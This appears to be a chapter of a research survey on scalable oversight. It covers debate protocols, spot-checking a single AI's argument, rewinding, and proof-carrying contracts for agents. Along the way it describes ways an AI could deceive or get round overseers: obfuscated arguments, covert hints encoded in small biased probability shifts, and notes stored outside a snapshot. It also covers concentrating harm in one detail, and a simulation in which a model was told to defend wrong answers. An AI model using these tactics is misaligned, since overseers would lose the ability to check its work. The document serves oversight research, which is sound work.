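In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests of the game with people as debaters and judges. They fixed several problems during the tests. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by adding cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate went after the statement.

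They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort. For example, a dishonest proposer can claim that a number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. The proposer divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and asserts that each contains none. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, so the critic knows that at least one assertion is false. But it can't tell which without finding a factor, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time. If the critic guesses, the proposer divides that interval into ten smaller ones.

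Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because an honest debater could explain to the judge why such an argument is suspicious. The arguments about physics in their tests were harder to tell from honest ones. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for building such arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

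Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is false. If the critic doesn't know which one, it can honestly say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and an overseer who checks a step at random will find it correct 999 times in 1,000. A dishonest critic could make the same complaint about an argument with no false steps. The overseer must therefore either reject many true conclusions or accept many false ones.

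This removes most of the benefit of the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify. Limiting debaters to P reduces debate from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which a fast checker with access to random numbers can verify a written proof.

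### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes one repair, in which the proposer writes out all *T* steps of its argument, each simple enough for a person to judge. The critic points to one step, and the overseer judges only that step, however long the argument is. The honest side can win on every question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other side does. The honest debater has to do only about *T* log *T* work.

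The critic can find the error here because every step is on the page and the theory lets it predict how a person would judge each one. The competition between the AIs is also essential. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the most famous theorems about proofs from a single prover become false when the checking involves a black box such as human judgment. (The next section covers ways to check a single AI's argument.)

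People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also allows for random answers. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and excludes one because it predicts that three quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects to this prediction, raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. The theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to such shares. If every share changes by at most a small amount, the probability of reaching the conclusion must not change by more than *K* times that amount.

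The number of human answers still doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is large. With the constants given in the protocol and *K* equal to 1, the observed share has to be within 1/600 of the prediction, and the overseer's side collects about 20 million answers about the one disputed study. A tighter analysis would probably need far fewer. Even then, the honest side is only guaranteed at least a 60% chance of winning, so the debate has to be repeated to reach a reliable verdict.

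A bigger limitation is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may answer a question with learned shortcuts that are hard to justify to a person. If it takes 1,000 such shortcuts and each needs 1,000 steps of justification, the proposer has to write a million steps. Listing the shortcuts and expanding only the one that the critic disputes would take about 2,000 steps, but the proposer could then include one false shortcut that neither AI can identify, which would bring back the problem of obfuscation.

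### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) keeps the short format but changes the critic's job. The proposer breaks its claim into subclaims, and the critic estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer must then find a probability that is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and break that subclaim down in the same way. After the last breakdown, the overseer judges one small claim. The proposer earns points for the size of the critic's errors, but only where it got the direction of the error right.

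An obfuscated argument now hurts the side that uses it, because a proposer that cannot locate the flaw in its own argument cannot show that the critic's probabilities are unreasonable. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer will probably choose a true one, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer uses the same kind of argument at the next level, the error falls to 0.01.

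However, a critic can also defeat a true argument by casting slight doubt on every subclaim. If a conclusion needs 100 subclaims to be true, a 1% chance of error in each could make it nearly certain that at least one is wrong. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. The 100-part argument has a *ρ* of 100, whereas a majority vote in which two thirds of the evidence supports the conclusion has a *ρ* of about 4. If the proposer cannot find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim.

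The guarantee against false claims is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds on average over a distribution of questions, so a dishonest proposer may still win on some of them. It also depends on who moves first. For each strategy the proposer might commit to, some critic keeps the proposer's average winnings low, but different strategies may require different critics (game theorists call this kind of solution a Stackelberg equilibrium). A critic trained against one proposer may therefore fail against another.

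The theorem also requires a highly capable proposer. For arguments with three levels and a *ρ* of 4, correct answers are guaranteed on more than 95% of questions only if the proposer can give a stable argument and answer every subclaim on all but about one question in 25,600. The critic's work can be large too, because the bound in the proof includes a factor of 2³*^q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

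The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability by how the probability of one subclaim depends on the others, whereas the corrected definition uses each subclaim's own probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof, and are now co-authors of the paper.

### Checking a few parts at random

The same three and Jonah Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI doing social science research that claims most of the published papers on a topic support one of its assumptions. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the AI says that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so the AI has misreported at least 17 of the 66. A critic that doesn't know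 which ones are misreported can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding one.

The general rule uses fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and *ρ* is the smallest total weight of all the subclaims that satisfies this condition. For the 66 papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and the total is about 3.9. If the conclusion is false, a critic that chooses subclaims with probability proportional to their weights picks a false one with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Fractional block sensitivity is the same as the stability in prover-estimator debate.

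Suppose the AI backs up its claim about each paper with 99 further claims, and each of those with 99 more, always saying that two thirds of them hold. The tree has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. The critic follows one random path down, and the overseer judges the claim at the end. If *ρ* is 4 and the top claim is false, the path ends at a false claim with probability at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The chance that *n* separate runs all fail to reach a false claim is at most (63/64)*ⁿ*, which falls below 1% at 293 runs. The overseer therefore needs to judge at most 293 claims instead of nearly a million.

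The result is very different if the AI says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it. One misreported paper would then overturn the claim, and the critic may have to check all 50. Over three levels, a run could have as little as a 1 in 125,000 chance of exposing a false claim. At that rate, it would take about 576,000 runs to have a 99% chance of detecting it. The protocol avoids this by setting a limit on *ρ* in advance. If the proposer's argument exceeds the limit, the critic can show this by calculation and wins at once, even if the claim is true. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being exactly right.

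Many safety claims have this form. "Every resource on this list is a duplicate" is false if even one item is not, so its sensitivity equals the length of the list. The same is true of the claim that no line in a program leaks data. For a short list, this doesn't matter, because the critic can read all of it and doubly-efficient debate applies. For a long plan, the proposer has to find an argument with lower sensitivity. Redundancy helps a lot. If an action is safe as long as one of three safeguards works, and the proposer claims that all three do, the sensitivity is only 1. If the action is unsafe, all three safeguards have failed, so checking any one of them shows that the claim is false.

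For arguments within the limit, the guarantee holds on every question, and honest play is again a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest proposer always wins, provided it can find a suitable argument and answer all the subclaims. The four protocols compare as follows, where *d* is the number of levels:

| Protocol | Where the guarantee holds | Kind of solution | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
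| Original debate (2018) | Every question | Perfect play by both sides | Unlimited computing power |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Every question | Dominant strategy | A full argument that people could check, written out |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Average over questions | Stackelberg equilibrium | A stable argument |
| Fractional block sensitivity (2026) | Every question, after about *ρᵈ* runs | Dominant strategy | A stable argument |

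The last protocol would work poorly with an overseer who makes mistakes. If the overseer wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, an honest proposer has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs, so the rule "reject the proposal if any run fails" would block nearly all honest proposals. The critic's side would instead have to count failures and compare them with the number that honest proposals usually produce, which requires more runs and a good estimate of the overseer's error rate.

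During training, the overseer doesn't have to catch every false claim. Suppose the proposer earns 1 point for each false claim that gets through, and the overseer exposes one false claim in 64. Lying then loses points on average if the penalty for an exposed claim is more than 63 points. Like the mechanism design results, this depends on the AI responding to rewards.

### Why no protocol can do much better

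Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many answers any method needs from the human-judgment oracle. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* and the claims at the bottom are all different, a method that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − *ε* needs at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρᵈ* answers. With *ρ* = 4, three levels (*d* = 3) and a 1% chance of error, the minimum is 63 answers, compared with the protocol's 293.

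The proof shows that for any plan for choosing which claims to check, there is a set of false claims at the bottom of the argument that overturns the conclusion but that the plan is unlikely to check. The chance that *m* checks find any of these false claims is at most *m*/*ρᵈ*. This bound holds even if the critic is honest and the checker can see the whole argument and adapt its plan along the way.

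Li and colleagues' bound applies to the total amount of checking, which includes both the critic's predictions of human judgment and the overseer's answers, so it doesn't rule out saving the overseer's time by giving more work to the critic. The bound is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the overseer answers only one question but the critic may have to predict an answer for every step. A critic that predicts people well could presumably also do most of the 293 checks itself and consult the overseer only when it finds a failure.

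It also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. Classical proof systems do better by using the mathematical structure of the calculation they check. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods would carry over to human judgment, because they would essentially require reading the code that a person's judgment runs on. They leave open whether weaker assumptions about people could help.

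### Learning to win honestly

A winning strategy is useful only if training can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't start out knowing the judge's standards. They have to infer those standards from one verdict at a time, without ever seeing the correct answers.

In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up in every round, and the proposer can choose between two arguments. The decisive argument leads to the right verdict whatever the critic replies, but with the weak one, the verdict depends on the reply. Suppose the critic aims only to minimize its worst-case losses. In the worst case, the proposer gives the right answer and the decisive argument every time, so the critic always loses and conceding is as good as any other strategy. But the proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong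 answer and the weak argument. If the critic concedes, the proposer wins and has no reason ever to change, so on average at least a quarter of all answers are wrong.

The remedy is to penalize the critic only for losses it could have avoided. It then opposes every claim, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are. Ordinary training, which rewards the critic for each win, would probably avoid this problem too. But in another example, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time even with this objective, whereas two that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers look into cooperative training, although this would remove the opposed interests that are supposed to prevent collusion.

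Wrong verdicts also cause more mistakes in debate than in ordinary learning. Suppose a learner would make up to *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong. In some problems, every learner then makes a number of mistakes proportional to *k* times *d*. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from *k* corrupted ones, the number is *k* plus a term that grows more slowly. A small rate of human error in debate can therefore cause a much larger rate of AI error, and more practice doesn't necessarily close the gap. These are worst cases in problems constructed for the purpose, and nobody has shown how close real debates come to them.

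Lechner and colleagues make a more general objection to the PSPACE tradition, which assumes that an AI knows better than people because it can compute more. They argue that much of the AI's advantage may come from facts and patterns it has learned from data, and that a debater can't easily break that kind of knowledge down into steps for the overseer to check.

### Honest debaters with other aims

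Even when a debate reaches the right verdict, the proposer can choose which true arguments to make. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe. The AI could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance was to blame, though nobody had asked about the cause. The overseer would be right to close the bridge, but might also form a view about who should pay for it.

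In doubly-efficient debate with random answers, a proposer can provably reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact with little effect on its chance of winning. The proposer reports a probability at each step, and the protocol tolerates small errors, so the proposer can add a sufficiently small amount Δ to every report if the fact is true and subtract it if the fact is false. The amount of information this reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where *T* is the number of steps, until the fact is fully revealed.

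This channel is slow. With *K* equal to 1, the guarantee about winning applies only if Δ is below 1/2,400, and Δ²*T* then reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Choosing which true sentences to include in an argument could probably convey much more information. The theorem also covers only what an observer could work out from the transcript. Holland and colleagues do not test whether anyone would notice the hint or act on it.

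One partial fix is to let the critic object when the proposer's reports have drifted in one direction over a window of *W* steps. A steady shift that passes unnoticed at each step then shows up in the average. Once the window is longer than 256 steps, the check starts to catch shifts that the original protocol would have allowed, and a window of 10,000 steps reduces the largest shift the proposer can safely make by a factor of about six. A longer window also gives the overseer's side more to audit. Because the check uses only the average, a proposer could still get past it by alternating the direction of its shifts in a pattern that its intended reader knows.

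## Spot-checking the argument of a single AI system

Debate requires a second AI that is about as capable as the first and has a reason to expose its mistakes. Most people who approve an agent's actions have no such second AI. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols for this case, in which one AI argues for a claim and the overseer checks a random sample of the argument. The guarantee covers only conclusions that a few wrong answers could not overturn, so it leaves out many of the actions people worry about most.

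### Why classical proofs do not carry over

Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a single prover can convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same range that debate reaches. The method rewrites a calculation as polynomials, so that one wrong step changes the result almost everywhere and a random test will probably expose it. This requires a complete description of the calculation. If one step is "ask the overseer whether this clause is fair", nobody can write that step as a polynomial, and the verifier can only learn the answer by asking.

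Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no method avoids this problem in general. They study calculations that consult a random function, whose answer to one question gives no information about its answer to any other. For some of these calculations, the number of questions the verifier must ask grows in proportion to the length of the calculation. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

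The proof relies on comparing two functions that differ in one random place. Suppose an AI claims that the overseer would approve all 1,000 clauses of a contract, but the overseer would reject exactly one. The AI can send the same messages as it would if every clause were fine, so the overseer will notice the difference only by reading the bad clause. An overseer who reads 100 clauses at random will miss it 90% of the time, however long they question the AI, whereas in a debate the critic can point to it.

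Someone's opinion of one clause helps predict their opinion of similar ones, so human judgment is not a random function. But a proof that relied on this would need a precise assumption about how people judge. Chen and colleagues instead make an assumption about the argument.

### Conclusions that survive some wrong answers

A calculation is *ε*-robust if its conclusion stays the same even if up to a share *ε* of the answers it uses are wrong. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 customer complaints by topic and concludes that most are about billing. The overseer accepts this conclusion only if the AI labeled at least 600 complaints as billing. If the conclusion is false, at most 500 complaints are really about billing, so at least 100 labels are wrong. An overseer who checks one label at random then has at least a one-in-ten chance of finding an error.

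The margin of the vote matters, as it did with the research papers in the debate example. Chen and colleagues rule out close votes by assuming that the calculation is robust on every input.

Robustness is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. An early mistake can then send the rest of the argument in the wrong direction, even if every later answer is correct for the question asked. Chen and colleagues count only the early mistake as an error, so the conclusion must still hold despite everything that follows from that mistake.

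Sampling also works only if the AI settles its answers before it knows which ones the overseer will check. With 1,000 labels, it can simply hand over the list. For an argument with a billion steps, Chen and colleagues use a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short string calculated from the whole record:

1. The AI records every question and answer in its argument and sends the fingerprint of the record.
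2. It proves, by a standard cryptographic method, that it has a record with this fingerprint that leads to the claimed conclusion.
3. The overseer's software picks 2/*ε* entries at random. The AI reveals them and shows that they match the fingerprint.
4. The overseer answers those questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the AI's.

If *ε* is 10%, the overseer answers 20 questions, whether the record has a thousand entries or a billion. A record with more than 10% wrong answers has at most a 0.9²⁰ chance of passing, or about 12%, and more questions reduce this chance. The guarantee assumes that the AI cannot find two records with the same fingerprint, so it does not cover an AI with unlimited computing power.

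A second version uses no cryptography and holds against any AI. Many slightly wrong records lie close to the true one, and each can lead to different later questions. An AI that could switch between them might always have one that suits the overseer's latest request. To prevent this, the AI must first send a checksum for each level of questions. A simple checksum is the sum of a list of numbers, which changes if exactly one number changes. Chen and colleagues use error-correcting codes to build checksums that differ for any two records close enough to the same original. This limits the AI to at most one such record at each level. That record may still be wrong, so the overseer still has to sample it. Longer arguments also need longer checksums, which means more work for the overseer's software.

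Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the protocols require the following from the overseer, where *d* is the number of levels of questions that depend on earlier answers:

| Protocol | Holds against | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust argument, all questions fixed in advance | Any AI | 1/*ε* |
| Robust argument, checksums | Any AI | *d*/*ε* |
| Robust argument, fingerprint | An AI with limited computing power | 1/*ε* |
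| Any argument, if a low-degree polynomial gives the answers | An AI with limited computing power | 1 |

The last protocol needs only one answer because two different polynomials of low degree can agree at only a few points. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers, and the verifier compares them with the truth at a single random point. If the polynomials have degree at most a million and the point is chosen from 2⁶⁴, a false answer anywhere goes undetected less than once in ten trillion tries. But the random point almost never corresponds to a real question. A computer can evaluate a polynomial built from a database at such a point, whereas a person cannot say what their judgment would be there. The protocol therefore suits claims about databases much better than claims about what an overseer would approve.

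The overseer's choice of questions also has to be unpredictable. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves this for schemes in which the AI writes a single proof that anyone can check by a fixed public procedure. Such a scheme may use a shared random string, but if the string is much shorter than the input and the AI can choose its claim after seeing the string, a few questions are not enough to verify the claim, even for robust calculations. An overseer should therefore pick the random sample of questions only after the AI has committed to its argument.

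All these protocols assume that someone has written down the procedure for reaching the conclusion and that the overseer lacks only the time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where people do not know how to do the task.

### Rewinding the AI

An overseer who controls the computer running the AI has another way to keep it from changing its answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the verifier save a snapshot of the AI just after it completes its record. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the snapshot, asks for another, and so on. Each time, the AI answers with no memory of the other requests, so it cannot adapt its record to them.

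This protocol needs about 1/*ε* answers from the overseer, uses no cryptography and holds even against an AI with unlimited computing power. Avoiding cryptography may become more valuable as AI improves. Guan and colleagues cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review when they wrote, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how hard some problems are. If correct, these results also lead to a faster algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography.

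The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything outside the snapshot. A coding agent that can write to a notes file, a log or a remote server could leave itself a message about which entries the verifier had already requested. The verifier would have to restore all of these along with the model, or cut off access to them during questioning.

Guan and colleagues measured how much computation the protocol requires, using the same kind of digit classifier that Irving and colleagues had used as a debate judge. The calculation runs the classifier on many random views of one image, each made up of six pixels, and takes a majority vote on whether the image shows a given digit. To keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion, the verifier had to consult the classifier about 76 times for 256 views and 80 times for 67 million. Compared with running the larger calculation directly,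 the verifier took about an eighth of the time and the prover took about 59 times as long.

The experiment shows that the number of checks barely grows with the size of the calculation. It does not show that real tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the vote was fairly one-sided. They also note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when the calculation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The experiment also did not count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although restoring a large model before each question would take time.

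### When the overseer makes mistakes

The protocols above treat the overseer's answers as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for a person who sometimes misreads a record or draws the wrong conclusion from it. The person repeatedly picks a detail, the AI supplies what is needed to check it, and the person checks it. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, but rejects it as soon as one fails or if time runs out first.

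To decide how many checks are enough, the protocol keeps a running score that starts at 1. Suppose a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most *q*, and the person performs a check correctly with probability at least *c*. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

Each passed check divides the score by *q̄*, and a failed check sets it to zero. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/*δ*, where *δ* is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For *δ* = 5%, the score must reach 20.

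By the first theorem, a false claim has probability at most *δ* of ever reaching this threshold, whatever the AI says. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score does not increase on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair or unfavorable game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The person can choose each check based on the conversation so far, as long as the bound *q* still holds.

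The second theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the person accepts a true claim. Let *a* be the chance that an honest AI supplies an adequate answer, and assume that *a* and *c* are the same in every round. If *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, the bound is (*ac*)^*K*. Each additional check lowers this bound, and the first theorem requires more checks for a lower *δ*, so lowering *δ* weakens the guarantee for true claims.

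In the example of the 1,000 complaints, doing enough checks to catch a false conclusion also means rejecting many true ones. If the conclusion is false, at least 10% of the labels are wrong, so a careful checker passes a random label at most 90% of the time. The chance that 29 checks all pass is then at most 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. But if the checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound labels, a true conclusion passes all 29 checks with probability 0.98²⁹, or about 56%. If the AI also fails to supply usable details for 1% of the checks, that probability drops to about 42%.

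Missed errors make the conflict worse. If the checker recognizes only half of the wrong labels, it must make 59 checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%, and a true conclusion then passes only about 30% of the time.

The overseer needs fewer checks if they are drawn only from the 600 labels that support the conclusion. All the errors that matter are among these labels, so if the conclusion is false, at least one in six of them is wrong. The required number of checks falls to 17, and a true conclusion then passes about 71% of the time.

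The overseer can also reject fewer true conclusions by tolerating some failed checks. If the overseer checks 76 of the 1,000 labels at random and accepts up to three failures, a false conclusion still passes less than 5% of the time, and a true one passes about 93% of the time. These figures assume that the overseer recognizes every wrong label and makes independent mistakes on sound ones. Alternatively, a second person could review each failed check. If that person also wrongly rejects 2% of sound labels, independently of the first, a true conclusion survives 29 checks about 99% of the time. The improvement would be much smaller if both people shared the same misunderstanding.

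A person may also want to investigate something suspicious instead of checking at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. Every passed check then raises the score by the same amount, whether it was random or a follow-up. But that amount reflects only the errors that random checks would catch, because the AI may have steered the follow-up questions toward sound parts of its argument. If the person checks at random only a fifth of the time, they need about five times as many rounds as they would with random checks alone.

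Dividing a review into small checks can still be better than doing one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to verify that a matrix **C** is the product of matrices **A** and **B**. The person can multiply **A** and **B** in full, or use a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. In this test, the person multiplies a random list *t* of zeros and ones by **B** and then by **A**, and compares the result with **C** times *t*. If any entry of **C** is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. With plausible but invented figures for human reliability, five tests keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 3.3% and accept a correct one at least 91% of the time. The bound on false acceptance is 6.2% for full multiplication, because the person may make a mistake in the long calculation. The advantage disappears if full multiplication is somewhat easier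 than they assumed.

Freivalds' test can catch a single wrong entry in a matrix product because the arithmetic carries the error into a result computed from many entries. Nobody knows of a similar test for human judgments, so a spot check will find a single bad clause in a contract only if it includes that clause.

The reliability *c* is the hardest number to justify. The theorems require it to hold at every point in the conversation and against every possible AI, including one that gives accurate details in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from an experiment cannot establish such a bound. (A later section covers how reliably people judge an AI's arguments.)

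### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a second language model played the human. The first model answered a multiple-choice question and listed claims in support of its answer. The second could accept, reject or challenge the weakest part. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and others were a subset of 513 from the harder benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. For each pair of models, the table gives the share of wrong and right initial answers that the second model accepted without the first ever changing its answer:

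| Questions | Answering model | Checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.4% | 54.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 25.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 73.5% |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was good evidence that Sonnet's answer was right. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted a slightly larger share of Sonnet's wrong answers than of its right ones. This may be because Haiku lacked the knowledge to check the difficult parts and challenged only what it partly understood.

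In another test, Zhang and colleagues told Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defenses. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 9.1%, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These rates do not estimate *δ*, because the checking model did not draw checks at random or keep a score, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. The two sets of instructions to deceive also cover very little of what an AI might try. Since no people took part, the simulations provide no information about *c* or how it changes as a reviewer gets tired. They are closer to an ordinary conversation with a chatbot about its answer than to the protocol in the theorems.

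Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment that would fill some of these gaps. People would review the same claims for the same total time in one of three ways: in one large check, in small checks of evidence laid out in advance, or in small checks of evidence that the AI supplies on request. Comparing the first two would show whether small checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether requesting evidence from the AI adds anything.

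### Proposals that turn on one detail

If an AI says that none of the 1,000 complaints mentions a safety hazard but exactly one does, an overseer who reads 29 of them at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. The overseer would have to read about 950 to have a 95% chance.

Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case in which an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has ten sessions and must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. If the organizer picks requirements at random and performs each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. A good schedule would almost never pass that many. An organizer who made no mistakes could find out whether the schedule was good by checking all 100 requirements once, but one with a 10% error rate would make about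 ten mistakes on average.

Sampling therefore works best for claims about proportions and totals. An overseer can use it to check whether most studies support a conclusion, whether an AI has mislabeled at most a few per cent of a dataset, or whether a migration copied nearly all records correctly. In these cases, the harm often depends on how many parts are wrong. An overseer who can tolerate a few errors and correct them later gets a useful guarantee from a few dozen checks.

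Many agent actions have no such tolerance. A payment to the wrong account, a program with one hidden backdoor and a deletion list that includes one live database can each do all their damage through a single detail. An AI that wanted to cause harm would have good reason to confine the harm to one detail. Chen and colleagues' opening example, a long legal contract, has the same problem because every passage must be correct for the claim to be true.

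Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against an AI that concentrates its false answers on one question. Suppose five people would judge each of a contract's 1,000 passages, and all five would reject one particular passage. The AI can make the contract look sound by misreporting three of those five answers, which is only 0.06% of the 5,000 total. Without redundancy, it would have to misreport one answer in 1,000, or 0.1%, so redundancy makes random sampling even less likely to find a false answer. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a formal guarantee.

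Redundancy in the action itself can be more useful. If an agent must make and test a backup before deleting anything, one wrong item on the list no longer causes a permanent loss, and the overseer can focus on checking the backup. A program could also check every item. If Grigorev's destroy command had listed 1,000 resources, a program could have instantly compared them all with a list of protected resources, provided somebody had written that list.

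## Machine-checked proofs attached to each action

A program can check a deletion list item by item only because somebody has stated the danger precisely enough for a computer to test. Formal proofs extend this kind of checking to claims with too many cases to test one at a time, such as the claim that a payment will stay within budget whatever fees the bank adds. The AI writes the proof in a formal language, a small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic, and the action runs only if the proof is correct. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one is usually quick, so an overseer can leave the search to a system they don't trust.

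### Proofs that travel with programs

George Necula described this division of labor in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never read memory outside its own area. The stranger sends a program together with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program what the proof has to establish, then checks the proof. Anyone who alters the program in transit either makes the proof fail the check or produces another program that follows the policy. The recipient therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program or why.

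In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI in the same way. In *Provably safe systems*, they argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans, and that AI would soon be able to do most of the formal proving. However intelligent a system is, it cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, so the check does not weaken as the AI gets more capable. They also hoped that researchers could extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to prove things about. A year later David Dalrymple and colleagues gave a general recipe for "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier.

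*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a method that requires a proof for every action, such as a proof that a payment is within a limit. The method requires no proof about the AI itself, so it avoids the far harder task of proving that an entire AI system is safe.

### Contract, obligation and Airlock

The parties first write a contract listing the conditions that must hold at every moment. They also need a model of each tool the agent may use. The model lists every state the system could pass through while the tool runs, including states caused by failures, delays and other people's changes.

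The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passwords, documents and money. To act, the agent names a tool, provides the tool's input and attaches a proof. The Airlock itself derives the statement to be proved, called the obligation, from the contract and the tool models. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the tool. Otherwise the tool doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message and can repair the proof or try something else.

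Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies the contract, and let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) mean that a call with input *i*, starting in state *s*, could lead to state *s*′ according to the model. The agent may see only part of the current state. For every state *s* that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see, it has to prove

∃*s*′ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) and ∀*s*′ (*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

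The first half means that the model includes at least one outcome for the call. The second half means that no possible outcome breaks the contract. Without the first half, a call with no listed outcomes would pass automatically, because any statement about every member of an empty list is true.

Suppose the budget is €2,000, the agent can see that it has spent €900, and it cannot see whether a further charge of €150 has gone through. It can prove that a booking of €950 is safe, because the total would be at most €2,000. It cannot prove this for a booking of €1,000, even if the €150 charge never went through. The state can also change while the agent works on its proof. Each proof must therefore allow for a stated number of the Airlock's background steps, and it expires once the Airlock has taken more than that.

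An ordinary permission system must decide immediately, so its author needs simple rules, such as a limit on each payment, and must ensure that everything they allow is safe. Under a proof-carrying contract, the author states only the total budget, and the agent may divide it in any way it can justify. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that no safe test can be more permissive. If another rule uses the same information and never allows a call that could break the contract under the models, then every call it allows also meets the obligation.

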